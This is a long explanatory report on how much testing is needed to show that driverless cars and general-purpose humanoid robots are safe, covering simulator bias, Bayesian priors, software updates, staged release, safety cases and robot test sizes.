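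The 0.983 comes from a relatively easy test. The researchers gave the world model each policy's sequence of actions, so the policy did not have to choose its actions from generated images. Mistakes in those images could have led it to act differently. GPT-5 then judged from the generated videos whether the robot had succeeded.

Simulated and real success rates can also be highly correlated even when the simulated rates are wrong. Suppose five policies succeed 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time in reality, and a simulator predicts 75, 80, 85, 90 and 95 percent. The correlation is exactly 1 and the ranking is perfect, but the simulated failure rate is half the real one for every policy.

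Simulators often overestimate success. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models tested made tasks look easier than they were. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes a model that generated successful endings for failed grasps, with the largest errors where policies rarely succeeded. The paper's fitted line predicts a success rate of about 18 percent for a policy that really succeeds 10 percent of the time, although the "real" rates in that comparison came from another simulator.

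In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether world models miss failures. They altered successful robot movements by loosening the grip, releasing the object early or overshooting, then carried out the altered movements to see which ones failed. A world model predicted the result of each. With a real arm moving a cup, a model given further training only on successes predicted an ending closer to success than to failure for 27 of 30 failed movements.

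Xu and colleagues repaired the models by training them on the altered movements and their true outcomes. On the real arm, the number of failures that looked like successes fell from 27 to 10 in one repaired model and to 12 in another. In a simulated set of tasks, the chance that a model scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure rose from 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 74 percent. But the share of successful movements for which the model wrongly predicted failure also rose, from 31 to 38 percent. The repair needs examples of failure, and developers have few or no examples of the rarest and most harmful failures.

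### Ranking two policies and predicting rare harm

Ranking two policies in simulation is easier than estimating their success rates, because an error that affects both equally cancels out. If policy A succeeds in 70 percent of real trials and policy B in 50 percent, a simulator that adds 15 points to each gives 85 and 65 percent, and A still ranks first. Developers can confirm the ranking with about 90 real trials of each policy, which give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size.

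A bound on rare harm has to be right in absolute terms. If a regulator allows one injury per 10,000 tasks, a simulator that shows half the true injury rate will pass a robot that causes nearly two. When a simulator is used to compare two policies, its errors on each can offset one another, but a bound on a single policy has no second error to offset the first. Confirming in reality that the robot meets the limit takes about 30,000 tasks without an injury.

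Comparing policies is no easier when the outcome is rare. If one policy injures someone once in 10,000 tasks and another once in 20,000, telling them apart with the same 80 percent chance takes about 470,000 real trials of each. The simulator's errors are also less likely to cancel, because a rare injury usually has a particular cause that the simulator either includes or leaves out. If simulated knives never get wet, a policy with a weak grip may look as safe as one with a firm grip.

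Even a ranking on common tasks holds only for policies like those used to check the simulator. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that gets into new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulator. A developer who keeps whichever version scores best in simulation will tend to select such policies.

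## Earlier evidence, software updates and release in stages

Developers usually spend years on simulations, scenario tests and design reviews before a driverless car carries its first passenger. RAND's calculation leaves out that work, because it counts only miles and deaths. It also assumes that the car stays the same and that its safety must be demonstrated before release. In practice, developers use earlier evidence, update the software and release cars in stages, and statisticians have worked out how much they can still claim about safety when they do.

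### What a prior adds

A prior is a probability distribution that describes an evaluator's beliefs about the failure rate before the test. Bayes' theorem updates it by multiplying the weight on each possible rate by the probability of the observed results at that rate, then rescaling the weights so they total one. After *n* miles without a death, the multiplier for a rate of λ deaths per mile is e^(−λn), which shifts weight from higher rates to lower ones.

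Suppose the evaluator knows nothing beforehand and gives every rate the same weight. The chance of driving another *m* miles without a death is then the average of e^(−λm) over the updated weights, which works out as

n / (n + m)

Littlewood and Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that, with little prior knowledge, a long run without failures gives only about even odds of another run equally long. Under the same assumption, after 275 million miles without a death, the chance of driving a further 27.5 million without one is 91 percent, but the chance for a further 2.75 billion is only 9 percent.

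Zhao and colleagues show that giving every rate the same prior weight also leads to almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles. Bayesian statistics therefore reduces the miles needed only if the evaluator has real knowledge to put into the prior. Strigini (2021) similarly argues, in slides on automated vehicles, that evaluators have to consider everything they know before the driving starts, and that even then the task may be very hard.

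### The most pessimistic prior

Few engineers could defend a complete prior probability distribution for a car's death rate. Picking a convenient curve adds unjustified assumptions, which can decide the result when the data contain no deaths. In conservative Bayesian inference, the evaluator states only a few beliefs and then uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

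Zhao and colleagues use three inputs:

- the engineering goal ε, a failure rate that the developers were aiming for
- the confidence θ, before any road testing, that the car has reached that goal
- a floor below which the rate cannot go, because a tire or an engine can fail even if the software is perfect

In the example, the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than the human rate, *p*, and the lower bound on the car's rate is one death per 10^15 miles. The claim to prove is that the car's rate is no higher than *p*.

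If nobody dies in the test, the most pessimistic prior puts all of θ exactly at the goal and all the remaining doubt just above *p*. A car much worse than *p* would probably have killed someone during the test, so a car barely on the wrong side of the line is the hardest to rule out. The odds that the claim is true, after *n* miles without a death, are

θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

Confidence of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1. An evaluator who starts with 90 percent confidence has odds of 9 to 1, so the test has to multiply those odds by 2.11. That takes ln(2.11)/(p − ε) miles, or 69 million.

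| Confidence before testing that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death needed for 95 percent confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10 and 90 percent, and the others follow from the same formula. An evaluator who starts with 50 percent confidence needs about as many miles as RAND calculated, and one with weak confidence needs far more. An evaluator who is already 95 percent sure needs no test, which is reasonable only if that confidence is well founded.

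The method is most useful when the target is modest. For farm or factory vehicles, Zhao and colleagues consider a claim of one failure per 1,000 miles with a goal of one per 10,000. With 90 percent prior confidence that the vehicles meet the goal, supporting the claim takes fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure, compared with about 3,000 under RAND's method.

After one death, the distance required with 90 percent prior confidence rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million for an exact classical test that allows one death. The increase is so large because the most pessimistic prior now puts the 90 percent at the floor of one death per 10^15 miles instead of at the goal, and a death would be very unlikely at that rate. With a floor of one death per 10^11 miles, the requirement would be about 710 million miles. The choice of floor hardly affects the requirement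 before any death but can more than double it after the first, and no road test could check which floor is right.

### Where the starting confidence comes from

Zhao and colleagues suggest that much of the prior confidence could come from safety monitors, simple subsystems that watch the main software and stop the car if something goes wrong. Engineers can verify a simple program with established methods, but not a large trained network. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, are less hopeful, because some dangerous situations are hard to detect and escape, and a monitor's effectiveness depends on the particular car it protects. Engineers therefore cannot measure the monitor's failure rate separately and multiply it by the main software's, just as Butler and Finelli could not multiply the failure rates of separately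 written programs.

Another source is a model that calculates the accident rate from its parts. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) describes a drive as a sequence of eight states. The car is at an intersection or between intersections, moving fast or slowly, and either braking for a hazard or not. When a hazard appears, the car may detect it, detect it late or overlook it, and the model calculates how often this ends in an accident. Most of the inputs are common enough to measure from ordinary driving, but some are not. A serious accident can happen only in the two states in which the car is braking at speed. In the recorded traffic, a vehicle already crossing an intersection fast went directly into braking at speed there only twice. A count of two is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 0.2 to 7.

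Developers can also test their software in simulations of past fatal crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence that the software avoids the mistakes that kill people now, but human crash records don't include mistakes that only a machine would make.

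### What an update does to the evidence

Driverless cars change often, and an evaluator who treats each version as a new system has to start counting again.

A software version that stays in service for six weeks covers 24 million miles at Waymo's pace of 4 million miles a week. If nobody dies, the 95 percent upper limit on its death rate is 3.0 divided by 24 million, or 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than 11 times the human rate of 1.09. The same fleet would need about 16 months without any change to the software to reach 275 million miles.

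Six weeks of driving, about 24 million miles, can show whether a new version causes fewer serious injuries than human drivers. Human drivers in Waymo's areas would have about five crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, so a version with none is very probably safer than they are. It is much harder to tell whether the new version is worse than the previous one. Waymo's record of three such crashes in 271.3 million miles implies about 0.27 in six weeks. If an update tripled that rate, the new version would still have a 45 percent chance of having no such crashes in six weeks. If the update made the rate ten times higher, the chance would be 7 percent.

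Waymo pools all versions of its driving system in its public statistics. Its main reasons are that splitting the miles would leave too few in each part for a clear result, and that its mileage has grown so quickly that the total already consists mostly of recent driving. It adds that researchers do the same for other technology, as when the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety combines several manufacturers' automatic braking systems in one study.

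Pooling gives a fair estimate of the technology's safety so far, but a bad update would barely change that estimate. If the next version had ten times the past rate of serious crashes and drove 24 million miles, the pooled total would rise from three crashes to between five and six on average. The estimated reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers would fall from 95 percent to 91 percent. Waymo agrees that the safety of a new release is a separate question, and says it tests every candidate version against acceptance criteria before release.

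Insurers face this problem when they set prices. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, argues that standard methods assume a fairly steady risk, whereas each software release changes the risk abruptly. His model gives every software version and every city its own effect on the claim rate. It also lets a version's effect vary by city. For example, software trained mainly in Phoenix might do worse when first used at San Francisco's denser intersections.

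### Arguing that the change did no harm

A developer who has changed a system only slightly would like to keep using evidence from the old version. Zhao and colleagues account for this by adding an input, the evaluator's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. They assume that the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, which is enough by itself to support the claim that it was as safe as human drivers.

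| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death that the new version needs | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | none |
| 99% | about 19 million | 5 weeks |
| 80% | about 170 million | 10 months |

Even a one percent chance that the update did harm requires five weeks of driving by a very large fleet. With 80 percent confidence that the update did no harm, the new version needs more miles than the 69 million the old one needed. This odd result occurs because testing of the old version started with 90 percent confidence that it had met the engineering goal, and that confidence carries over to the new version only through the weaker claim that it is probably no worse.

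More miles with the old version do not solve this problem. If the evaluator is 90 percent confident that the update did no harm, the same formula still requires about 87 million new miles after 275 million old ones. The old miles can show that the old version was good, but they contain no information about the effect of the update. Beyond a certain point, a longer record even raises the requirement, because the lower the old version's failure rate appears, the wider the range of rates that would make the new version worse.

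This confidence should depend heavily on what the developer changed. Cruise's fix after the October 2023 crash kept the car stationary after one kind of collision, and engineers could trace what that change affected. Retraining a neural network can change its response to any situation, including those it used to handle well. Zhao and colleagues treat a thorough retraining as a significant update for this purpose. They consider the argument that a separate safety monitor keeps the overall rate steady while the main software evolves, but concede that changing the network also changes the failures the monitor has to catch.

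Engineers usually check a new version with a regression test, rerunning it on cases that the old version passed. This works well for keeping old faults from coming back, and the comparison takes little effort because both versions face identical cases. But it has the same statistical limit as other scenario tests, because even thousands of random cases without a failure cannot rule out a crash rate far above the human one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that every software version needs some road testing, since reliability does not always improve from one version to the next.

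### New cities and seasons

Moving the same software to a new city raises the same problem, and Zhao and colleagues use the same formula for it. The table above applies with "city" in place of "version". An evaluator who is 99 percent sure that the new city is no more dangerous than the first needs 19 million miles there, and one who is 80 percent sure needs 170 million.

Waymo's record gives some support for applying safety evidence from one city to another. Its injury crash rate ranged from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across its five areas, while the human benchmarks ranged from 1.95 to 6.71, so the software's performance seems to depend less on the city than human drivers' does. Waymo says that each round of release and measurement builds confidence that its process will give similar results elsewhere. But none of the five areas gets much snow, so the record gives little evidence of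 how the software would perform in a snowy city.

Jang calculated how much a city's own record should count in setting its insurance price, a fraction insurers call a credibility weight. At 1 the price would depend only on the city's own claims, and at 0 only on what the insurer expects from the other cities. Using 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, he found weights between 0.12 and 0.46, so even in the best-documented city most of the estimate came from elsewhere. A weight can be low because the city has little data or because the cities differ little from one another, and four cities are too few to tell which with much confidence. He also trained a measure of how similar cities are in their roads, intersections and pedestrian traffic, but estimated that its advantage would be detectable only with about twelve cities.

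A system can also move to an easier setting. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven in a city through the winter and continues into the summer. They object to the common practice of counting either all of the old evidence or none of it. In their example, difficult situations make up 14 percent of winter scenarios and 9 percent of summer ones, and the evaluator is 90 percent confident that summer is no worse. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then count as about 120 summer ones.

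That exchange rate is for a modest claim, at most one failure in 1,000 scenarios, and it gets worse as winter evidence accumulates, because the contribution of that evidence levels off. The 90 percent confidence that summer is safer is also a judgment. The fall from 14 to 9 percent makes the claim plausible, but the example gives no basis for choosing 90 percent over 80 or 99.

### Release in stages

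The remaining premise is that safety has to be demonstrated before release. A developer can instead release a few cars, watch them, and release more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues call this bootstrapping confidence. They replace a claim about the failure rate with a more modest one about a limited period, for example that a fleet has a 90 percent chance of getting through the next year without an accident caused by its self-driving functions.

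Aviation offers a precedent for release in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that one type of airliner may make 100 million flights or more over its life, while flight tests before certification might cover only about 1,000. No feasible amount of testing could support a claim about the whole lifetime. The paper argues that regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months of operation with a small number of aircraft. Evidence from those months then supports confidence in the next six with a larger fleet, and so on.

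A simple version of the calculation shows how far each stage can go. Let θ be the confidence, before any driving, that the car is practically free of faults that could seriously hurt someone. If it does have such a fault, let *u* be the chance that it would nevertheless have got through the first *n* miles without a mishap. The chance of getting through another *m* miles is then

[θ + (1 − θ)u^(1 + m/n)] / [θ + (1 − θ)u]

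Nobody knows *u*, so the evaluator takes the value that gives the lowest chance. The most dangerous fault is one of intermediate frequency, because a common fault would already have appeared and a very rare one would probably stay hidden through the next stage as well. Cruise's post-crash fault was of this kind, since its cars had driven about 5 million miles before it appeared.

If θ is 90 percent and the accepted risk is 5 percent per stage, each stage can be about three times as long as all the driving before it.

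| Stage | Miles already driven without a mishap | Miles allowed in the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 million | 15 million |
| 2 | 20 million | 60 million |
| 3 | 80 million | 240 million |

The risk over all three stages is at most about 9 percent, rather than 15 (three times 5), because the evaluator's total doubt about the car was only 10 percent. Bishop and colleagues call the distance allowed the confidence horizon, and stress that a growing fleet reaches it sooner. If the first 5 million miles took three months, the same cars would need nine months to drive the next 15 million, but three times as many cars would need only three. A regulator can therefore limit the risk by restricting how fast the fleet grows.

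The risk accepted depends almost entirely on the starting confidence. If an honest estimate of θ were 70 percent instead of 90, the same first stage would carry a risk of up to 16 percent. When the original doubt is small, a stage three times as long as the driving so far carries a risk of roughly half that doubt, however many miles the fleet has covered.

The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same between stages. If the developer updates the software, the earlier miles become weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on the confidence that the update did no harm. A mishap rules out the possibility that the car is free of faults, so the developer has to find the cause and build a new argument. Bishop and colleagues expect the approach to be easiest for machines such as an autonomous crane in a factory or a heavy truck in an open-pit mine, where the surroundings are simple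 and there is less pressure to keep changing the design. It is hardest for cars sold to millions of people. Even an excellent fleet of that size will eventually kill someone, so staged release can guide only the early years.

### Releasing early, and who bears the risk

The best-known argument against waiting too long to release autonomous cars is in RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017). As Waymo summarizes it, releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers can prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

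About 39,000 people a year die on American roads. As a rough calculation, suppose automated cars could take over a tenth of the driving, which accounts for about 3,900 of those deaths. Cars that are 10 percent safer than people would save 390 lives a year, or 3,900 over ten years, compared with keeping them off the road for that time. If experience on the road also made the cars 90 percent safer after five years instead of ten, the total saved would be 19,500. Most of that benefit depends on the assumption that early release speeds up improvement. If developers could learn as quickly from simulation and supervised driving, the case for releasing barely better cars would be much weaker.

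Nobody could confirm before release that a car is 10 percent safer than human drivers, since that takes about 51 billion miles of driving by RAND's formula. After release, cars doing a tenth of American driving would cover some 300 billion miles a year. If they were 10 percent deadlier than human drivers, the death count would have an 80 percent chance of showing this after about 59 billion miles, or a little over ten weeks. By then they would have killed about 64 more people than human drivers would have over the same distance.

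Judged only by the number of lives, risking 64 deaths to possibly save thousands looks like a good bet, provided that someone has the power to take the cars off the road. The main objection is that the people who make the bet are not the people who could lose it. A passenger chooses to get into a driverless car, but a pedestrian crossing in front of it has not agreed to the risk, and the developer earns money if the cars succeed. Staged release strengthens this objection because residents of the first city carry most of the early danger, while everyone else benefits from what the developer learns there.

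The usual reply is that human drivers, including new ones, also impose risks without consent. They do, but a company can put the same untested decision on thousands of streets at once, whereas a new driver endangers people on only a few. The reply is stronger when the people exposed to the risk also benefit. Waymo reports 7 injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93, so pedestrians in its cities seem to have gained, though they could not have known they would when the first cars arrived.

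Strigini (2023) suggested in a talk that people can accept "safe" as meaning a low probability of accidents, but are uneasy about being unsure of that probability. Bootstrapping asks the public to accept that uncertainty. A regulator who used it openly would have to say that the cars are probably safe, that there is one chance in ten that they are not, and that the next stage would help to find out.

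### Safety cases and the judgment in them

The new UN rules require a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides that broad claim into narrower ones and attaches evidence to each. Waymo's top-level claim is that its driverless service poses no unreasonable risk. The company breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria for them, and checks each new version's hardware and software design, driving behavior and operations before release. Afterwards, it uses crash statistics to check whether this process works.

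UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, also calls for a safety case. Bishop and colleagues explain that under UL 4600 developers update the case with what they learn in operation. The evidence includes lagging indicators, such as the number and severity of crashes, and leading indicators, such as near-misses or features of the development process that may predict crashes. This makes the case well suited to combining priors with evidence from scenario tests, simulations and staged release.

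Each of these approaches still requires judgment. Somebody has to decide whether the list of hazards is long enough, whether a simulator is close enough to reality, and whether to require 99 percent confidence or only 80 that an update did no harm. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider expert judgment inevitable in such cases because much of the uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge of the system rather than from chance.

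The size of that uncertainty can swamp the number at the top of the argument. Strigini (2025) illustrated this at a workshop. Suppose a safety case concludes that the chance of a mishap is one in 10 million per mission, and there is a 90 percent chance that its reasoning is sound. If the reasoning is wrong, the true chance might be as high as one in 100. The chance to plan for is then

0.9 × 10^(−7) + 0.1 × 10^(−2) ≈ 10^(−3)

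This is 10,000 times worse than the headline claim, and almost all of it comes from the 10 percent doubt, so making the headline number smaller would barely change the total. Strigini suggests adding a backup claim that would hold even if the main argument failed. If other evidence supports a chance of one in 10,000 in that event, the total falls to about one in 100,000. He adds that safe operation under close monitoring should also gradually reduce the doubt.

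Doubts of this size are realistic. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly wrong an assessment made before operation can be, although both industries assess safety more thoroughly than most.

In principle, evidence can support even the judgment. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks later proved as safe as claimed. This again means counting failures. Showing with 95 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of such safety cases are sound takes 29 earlier cases with no failures, or 46 with one. Only a handful of companies have run driverless cars on public roads, and Cruise, one of the largest, had a fault that its own checks had missed.

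## Why a general-purpose robot has no single failure rate

Unlike a driverless car, which does one job, a general-purpose robot is supposed to fold laundry in one house, unload a dishwasher in the next and carry boxes in a warehouse, with the same body and often the same software. Most of the robots that companies now sell or pilot for this purpose are humanoids, with a head, a torso and two arms, mounted on legs or a wheeled base. Developers increasingly control them with vision-language-action models, neural networks trained to turn camera images and an instruction in ordinary words into movements.

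### Robots sold and robots at work

Estimates of how many humanoid robots exist differ widely. The research firm Counterpoint counted over 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, put the figure at about 19,100, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026). But a Chinese ministry official said that China alone produced more than 40,000 in those six months, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). Robots produced are not necessarily shipped, and companies disagree about what counts as a humanoid. Unitree, which mainly makes walking robots, objects to its competitor Agibot counting robots on wheels.

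Few humanoid robots do ordinary work. *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), a Spanish-language news article, gives Counterpoint's breakdown by use as 33.6 percent for entertainment, 27 percent for research and collecting training data, 19 percent for guiding people in public places, 12.8 percent for manufacturing and 4.9 percent for logistics. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, found that about 7,000 humanoids were sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use. Many buyers wanted them for research, and carmakers were running pilots with at most a few dozen robots per plant, according to *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

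Reported injuries have mostly been minor. In June 2026, a Unitree G1, a 35-kilogram (77-pound) humanoid, was performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang when it kicked a kindergarten boy who had leaned in close. The boy was reportedly not seriously hurt, according to Lim (2026) in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, an article for The Asia Business Daily. Another G1 had injured a child with its arm during a dance in March. Engineers said the kicking robot had worked "as intended," according to Prada (2026) in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*. A failure rate that counted only malfunctions would therefore leave out this injury.

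People also provoke robots in ways the manufacturers may not have tested. Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026) describes a customer in a shop in Saratov, Russia, who offered a robot his hand and then pushed its shoulder when it did not respond. The robot began kicking and swinging its arms as it moved toward him, and two employees had to hold it back.

Conventional factory robots, which are much stronger, have killed people. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in an accident registry, describes a 63-year-old worker who adjusted a sensor inside a robot cell in 2018 and asked the operator to restart the machines. The worker watched two cycles without incident, then stepped into one robot's area during the third, and its arm struck him on the head.

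These accounts don't give an injury rate, because nobody publishes the hours the robots worked. If the 22,000 humanoids in Counterpoint's count each ran for an hour a day over six months, they would accumulate about 4 million hours, compared with about 670,000 at ten minutes a day. The injury reports are incomplete too. Viral videos show what happens in front of a crowd, and the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) still wants better ways to identify and track injuries involving robots, according to Safety+Health's *NIOSH exploring how construction workers and robots can safely coexist*.

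### What driving has and these robots lack

For cars, the mile is a natural unit of exposure, because a car that drives twice as far on the same roads has about twice as many chances to crash. A robot's hours vary much more in risk, since standing at a reception desk is far less dangerous than carrying pans of boiling water. Counting tasks instead of hours creates another problem, because somebody has to decide what one task is. If unloading a dishwasher takes 40 grasps, a developer who counts each grasp as a task will report a failure rate 40 times lower than one who counts the whole job, for the same number of broken plates.

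Driving also has a long accident record for people doing the same activity. Waymo could build its human benchmark because police record crashes and governments measure traffic. Hospitals record burns and falls at home, but not how often people carry a pan without spilling it. Some robot accidents have no close equivalent among people doing the same chores. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a study group of the engineering society IEEE warns that a walking robot that fails catastrophically may fall and trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person.

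Warehouses come closer to having such a record, because employers log injuries at sites with and without robots. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran compared Amazon's warehouses using partial data on more than 150 sites from 2016 to 2019. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) reports that the sites with robots had 40 percent fewer severe injuries but 77 percent more non-severe ones, and that faster work contributed to the increase. Whether robots made the warehouses safer depends on which injuries one counts. A test that recorded only robots hitting people would miss strains caused by a faster pace.

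Traffic agencies know roughly how American driving divides between highways and city streets and between day and night, but the current mix of humanoid uses is uncertain. Smart Analytics says that industrial and commercial uses account for over 70 percent of shipments, which fits Counterpoint's breakdown only if entertainment counts as a commercial use. Counterpoint also expects industrial and service work to overtake entertainment and research within five years. If it is right, a failure rate measured on today's mix would soon be out of date.

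### An average that fits no owner

A failure rate is an average over a mix of uses. If a robot spends a share w₁ of its hours on one kind of use, with failure rate λ₁, a share w₂ on another, and so on, its overall rate is

λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + w_u λ_u

Suppose a robot can do three jobs, one of them much more dangerous than the others. The manufacturer chooses the share of testing spent on each job, but the owner chooses how much the robot does each one afterwards.

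| Use | Serious injuries per million hours | Share of test hours | Share in a household | Share in a café |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | 0.01 | 70% | 80% | 0% |
| Washing dishes | 0.1 | 28% | 20% | 50% |
| Carrying hot liquids | 10 | 2% | 0% | 50% |
| **Overall rate per million hours** | | **0.24** | **0.03** | **5.05** |

The manufacturer could truthfully report 0.24 serious injuries per million hours, which would easily meet a limit of one per million. The household's rate is one-eighth of that, and the café's is 21 times as high. The published rate is wrong for both, even though the test was accurate and neither owner misused the robot.

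Driving has the same problem on a smaller scale, since death rates vary from state to state. But a robotaxi company decides where its cars drive, so it controls the mix of driving conditions behind any rate it claims. Once a manufacturer sells a general-purpose robot, the buyer decides where and how to use it.

An evaluator who knows how far owners can depart from the test mix can still give a limited guarantee. If no owner gives any kind of use more than *k* times its share of the test hours, each term in the formula grows by a factor of at most *k*, so no owner's rate can exceed *k* times the tested rate. The café carries hot liquids for 50 percent of its hours instead of 2 percent, so *k* is 25 and the ceiling is 5.9 injuries per million hours, a little above the café's true rate. To guarantee such a café a rate below one per million hours, the evaluator would have to show a tested rate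 below one per 25 million. Showing that with 95 percent confidence takes 75 million hours without a serious injury.

This guarantee fails for any use absent from the test, because that use's share of the test was zero and even one hour of it is infinitely more. Owners do find such uses. In November 2026, a team entered a G1 in a climbing competition on Mount Tai in China, on a route with more than 3,100 steps. The robot overheated, and staff carried it down on a stretcher (de Boer, 2026, *A Humanoid Robot Got Carried Down a Mountain on a Stretcher*).

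A regulator concerned only with total injuries, or an insurer with thousands of customers, could reasonably use the average over all owners, measured after sale. But the café's staff could learn very little about their own risk from that average, and it would change whenever owners changed what they asked the robots to do.

### From 50 trials to 3 billion hours

Robot developers usually count attempts at a task. If a robot completes 50 attempts without a failure, the highest failure probability still compatible with that run at 95 percent confidence is

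1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8 percent

A robot with that failure rate would fail about once in every 17 attempts, which may be tolerable for dropped laundry but not for injuries.

If a regulator allows one serious injury per million hours, showing with 95 percent confidence that a robot meets that limit takes 3 million hours without a serious injury. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 8 hours a day, would need about a year, if they all run the same software throughout and fail independently of one another.

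The limit isn't especially strict. A robot working 8 hours every day accumulates 2,920 hours a year, so at the limit about one in 340 robots would seriously injure someone each year. Among 100,000 such robots, there would be 292 serious injuries a year. The limit is about one-fifth of the hourly rate of serious crashes that Waymo's benchmark implies for human drivers, if they average 25 miles per hour.

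Suppose the robots have 1,000 kinds of use, and each needs its own claim because owners choose the mix. The total becomes 3 billion hours, which would take the 1,000 robots about a thousand years. That testing would give 95 percent confidence in each claim separately. Being 95 percent confident that all 1,000 limits are right requires much higher confidence in each one, which raises the total to about 10 billion hours.

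One can reasonably object to testing every kind of use from scratch, because a robot that can grasp wet plates can probably grasp wet cups, so hours spent on one are some evidence about the other. How much they count depends on the evaluator's confidence that the second use is no more dangerous. In the calculations that Zhao and colleagues made for new cities and software updates, even a 1 percent doubt about this added substantially to the testing required. The number of kinds is also partly the evaluator's choice. Putting plates and cups in one category halves the required hours, but it assumes the similarity that the test was supposed to show.

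Robots already in service could supply the hours, but too slowly for rare uses. If 100,000 robots worked 8 hours a day, divided equally among the 1,000 uses, each use would reach 3 million hours in about ten years. But owners will not divide the time equally. A use that takes up one hour in 100,000 would get 2,920 hours a year and would need about a thousand years to reach 3 million.

### How researchers test robots now

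Most published tests of trained robots are far too small to support claims like these. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robots with multi-fingered hands. Of these, 89 used real robots, and 19 of those 89 did not say how many trials they ran. Among the 39 papers that gave a count for each task or condition, the most common count was 10 trials. The table shows what such counts can establish at 95 percent confidence.

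| Trials | Margin of error when half succeed | Highest failure probability after a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±26 points | 26% |
| 20 | ±20 points | 14% |
| 50 | ±13 points | 5.8% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 3.0% |

Success rates from different laboratories are also hard to compare. Abuelsamen found that 98 of the papers defined success, and that no two defined it the same way. For grasping, one paper required the robot to hold an object 10 centimeters above the table for 20 seconds, while another accepted half a second in simulation.

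Tests on unfamiliar objects are smaller still. Only 40 of the 113 papers reported how many they used, and half of those used ten or fewer. Performance can fall sharply when conditions change. In The Colosseum, a benchmark for robots with simple grippers, changing one aspect of the scene cut success by a third to a half, and changing all of them at once cut it by more than three quarters. For the successor to Google's Gemini Robotics model, tested on the humanoid Apollo, Abuelsamen reports progress scores between 0.62 and 0.74 across five kinds of unfamiliar condition. Those scores measure partial progress through a task, so they do not show how often the robot finished or did something dangerous.

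Some laboratories now test robots more carefully. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), from Cornell University and Toyota Research Institute, criticizes reporting a success rate without the number of runs, the starting conditions or a description of the failures. A later Toyota team ran 50 hardware trials for each task, policy and condition, in random order and without telling evaluators which policy was in control. Abuelsamen's survey also covers RoboArena, in which seven institutions compared pairs of policies hundreds of times with similar precautions but did not report confidence intervals. AutoEval, a largely automated test station, made about 850 attempts in 24 hours with three human interventions. At that pace, one station would take almost ten years to make the 3 million attempts needed to show that the chance of injury is at most one in a million per attempt.

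Some statistical methods reduce the number of trials needed to compare two robot policies. A sequential test lets evaluators check results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one that needs 10 to 50 trials and cuts the number by up to 32 percent. Grading each attempt by how much of the task the robot completed can reduce the number further. Abuelsamen cites work by Snyder and colleagues in which a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish took 18 with graded scores. These methods help developers choose the better policy, but they don't help with rare injuries, since a robot that completes 90 percent of a task and then injures someone by dropping a knife would still get a good grade.

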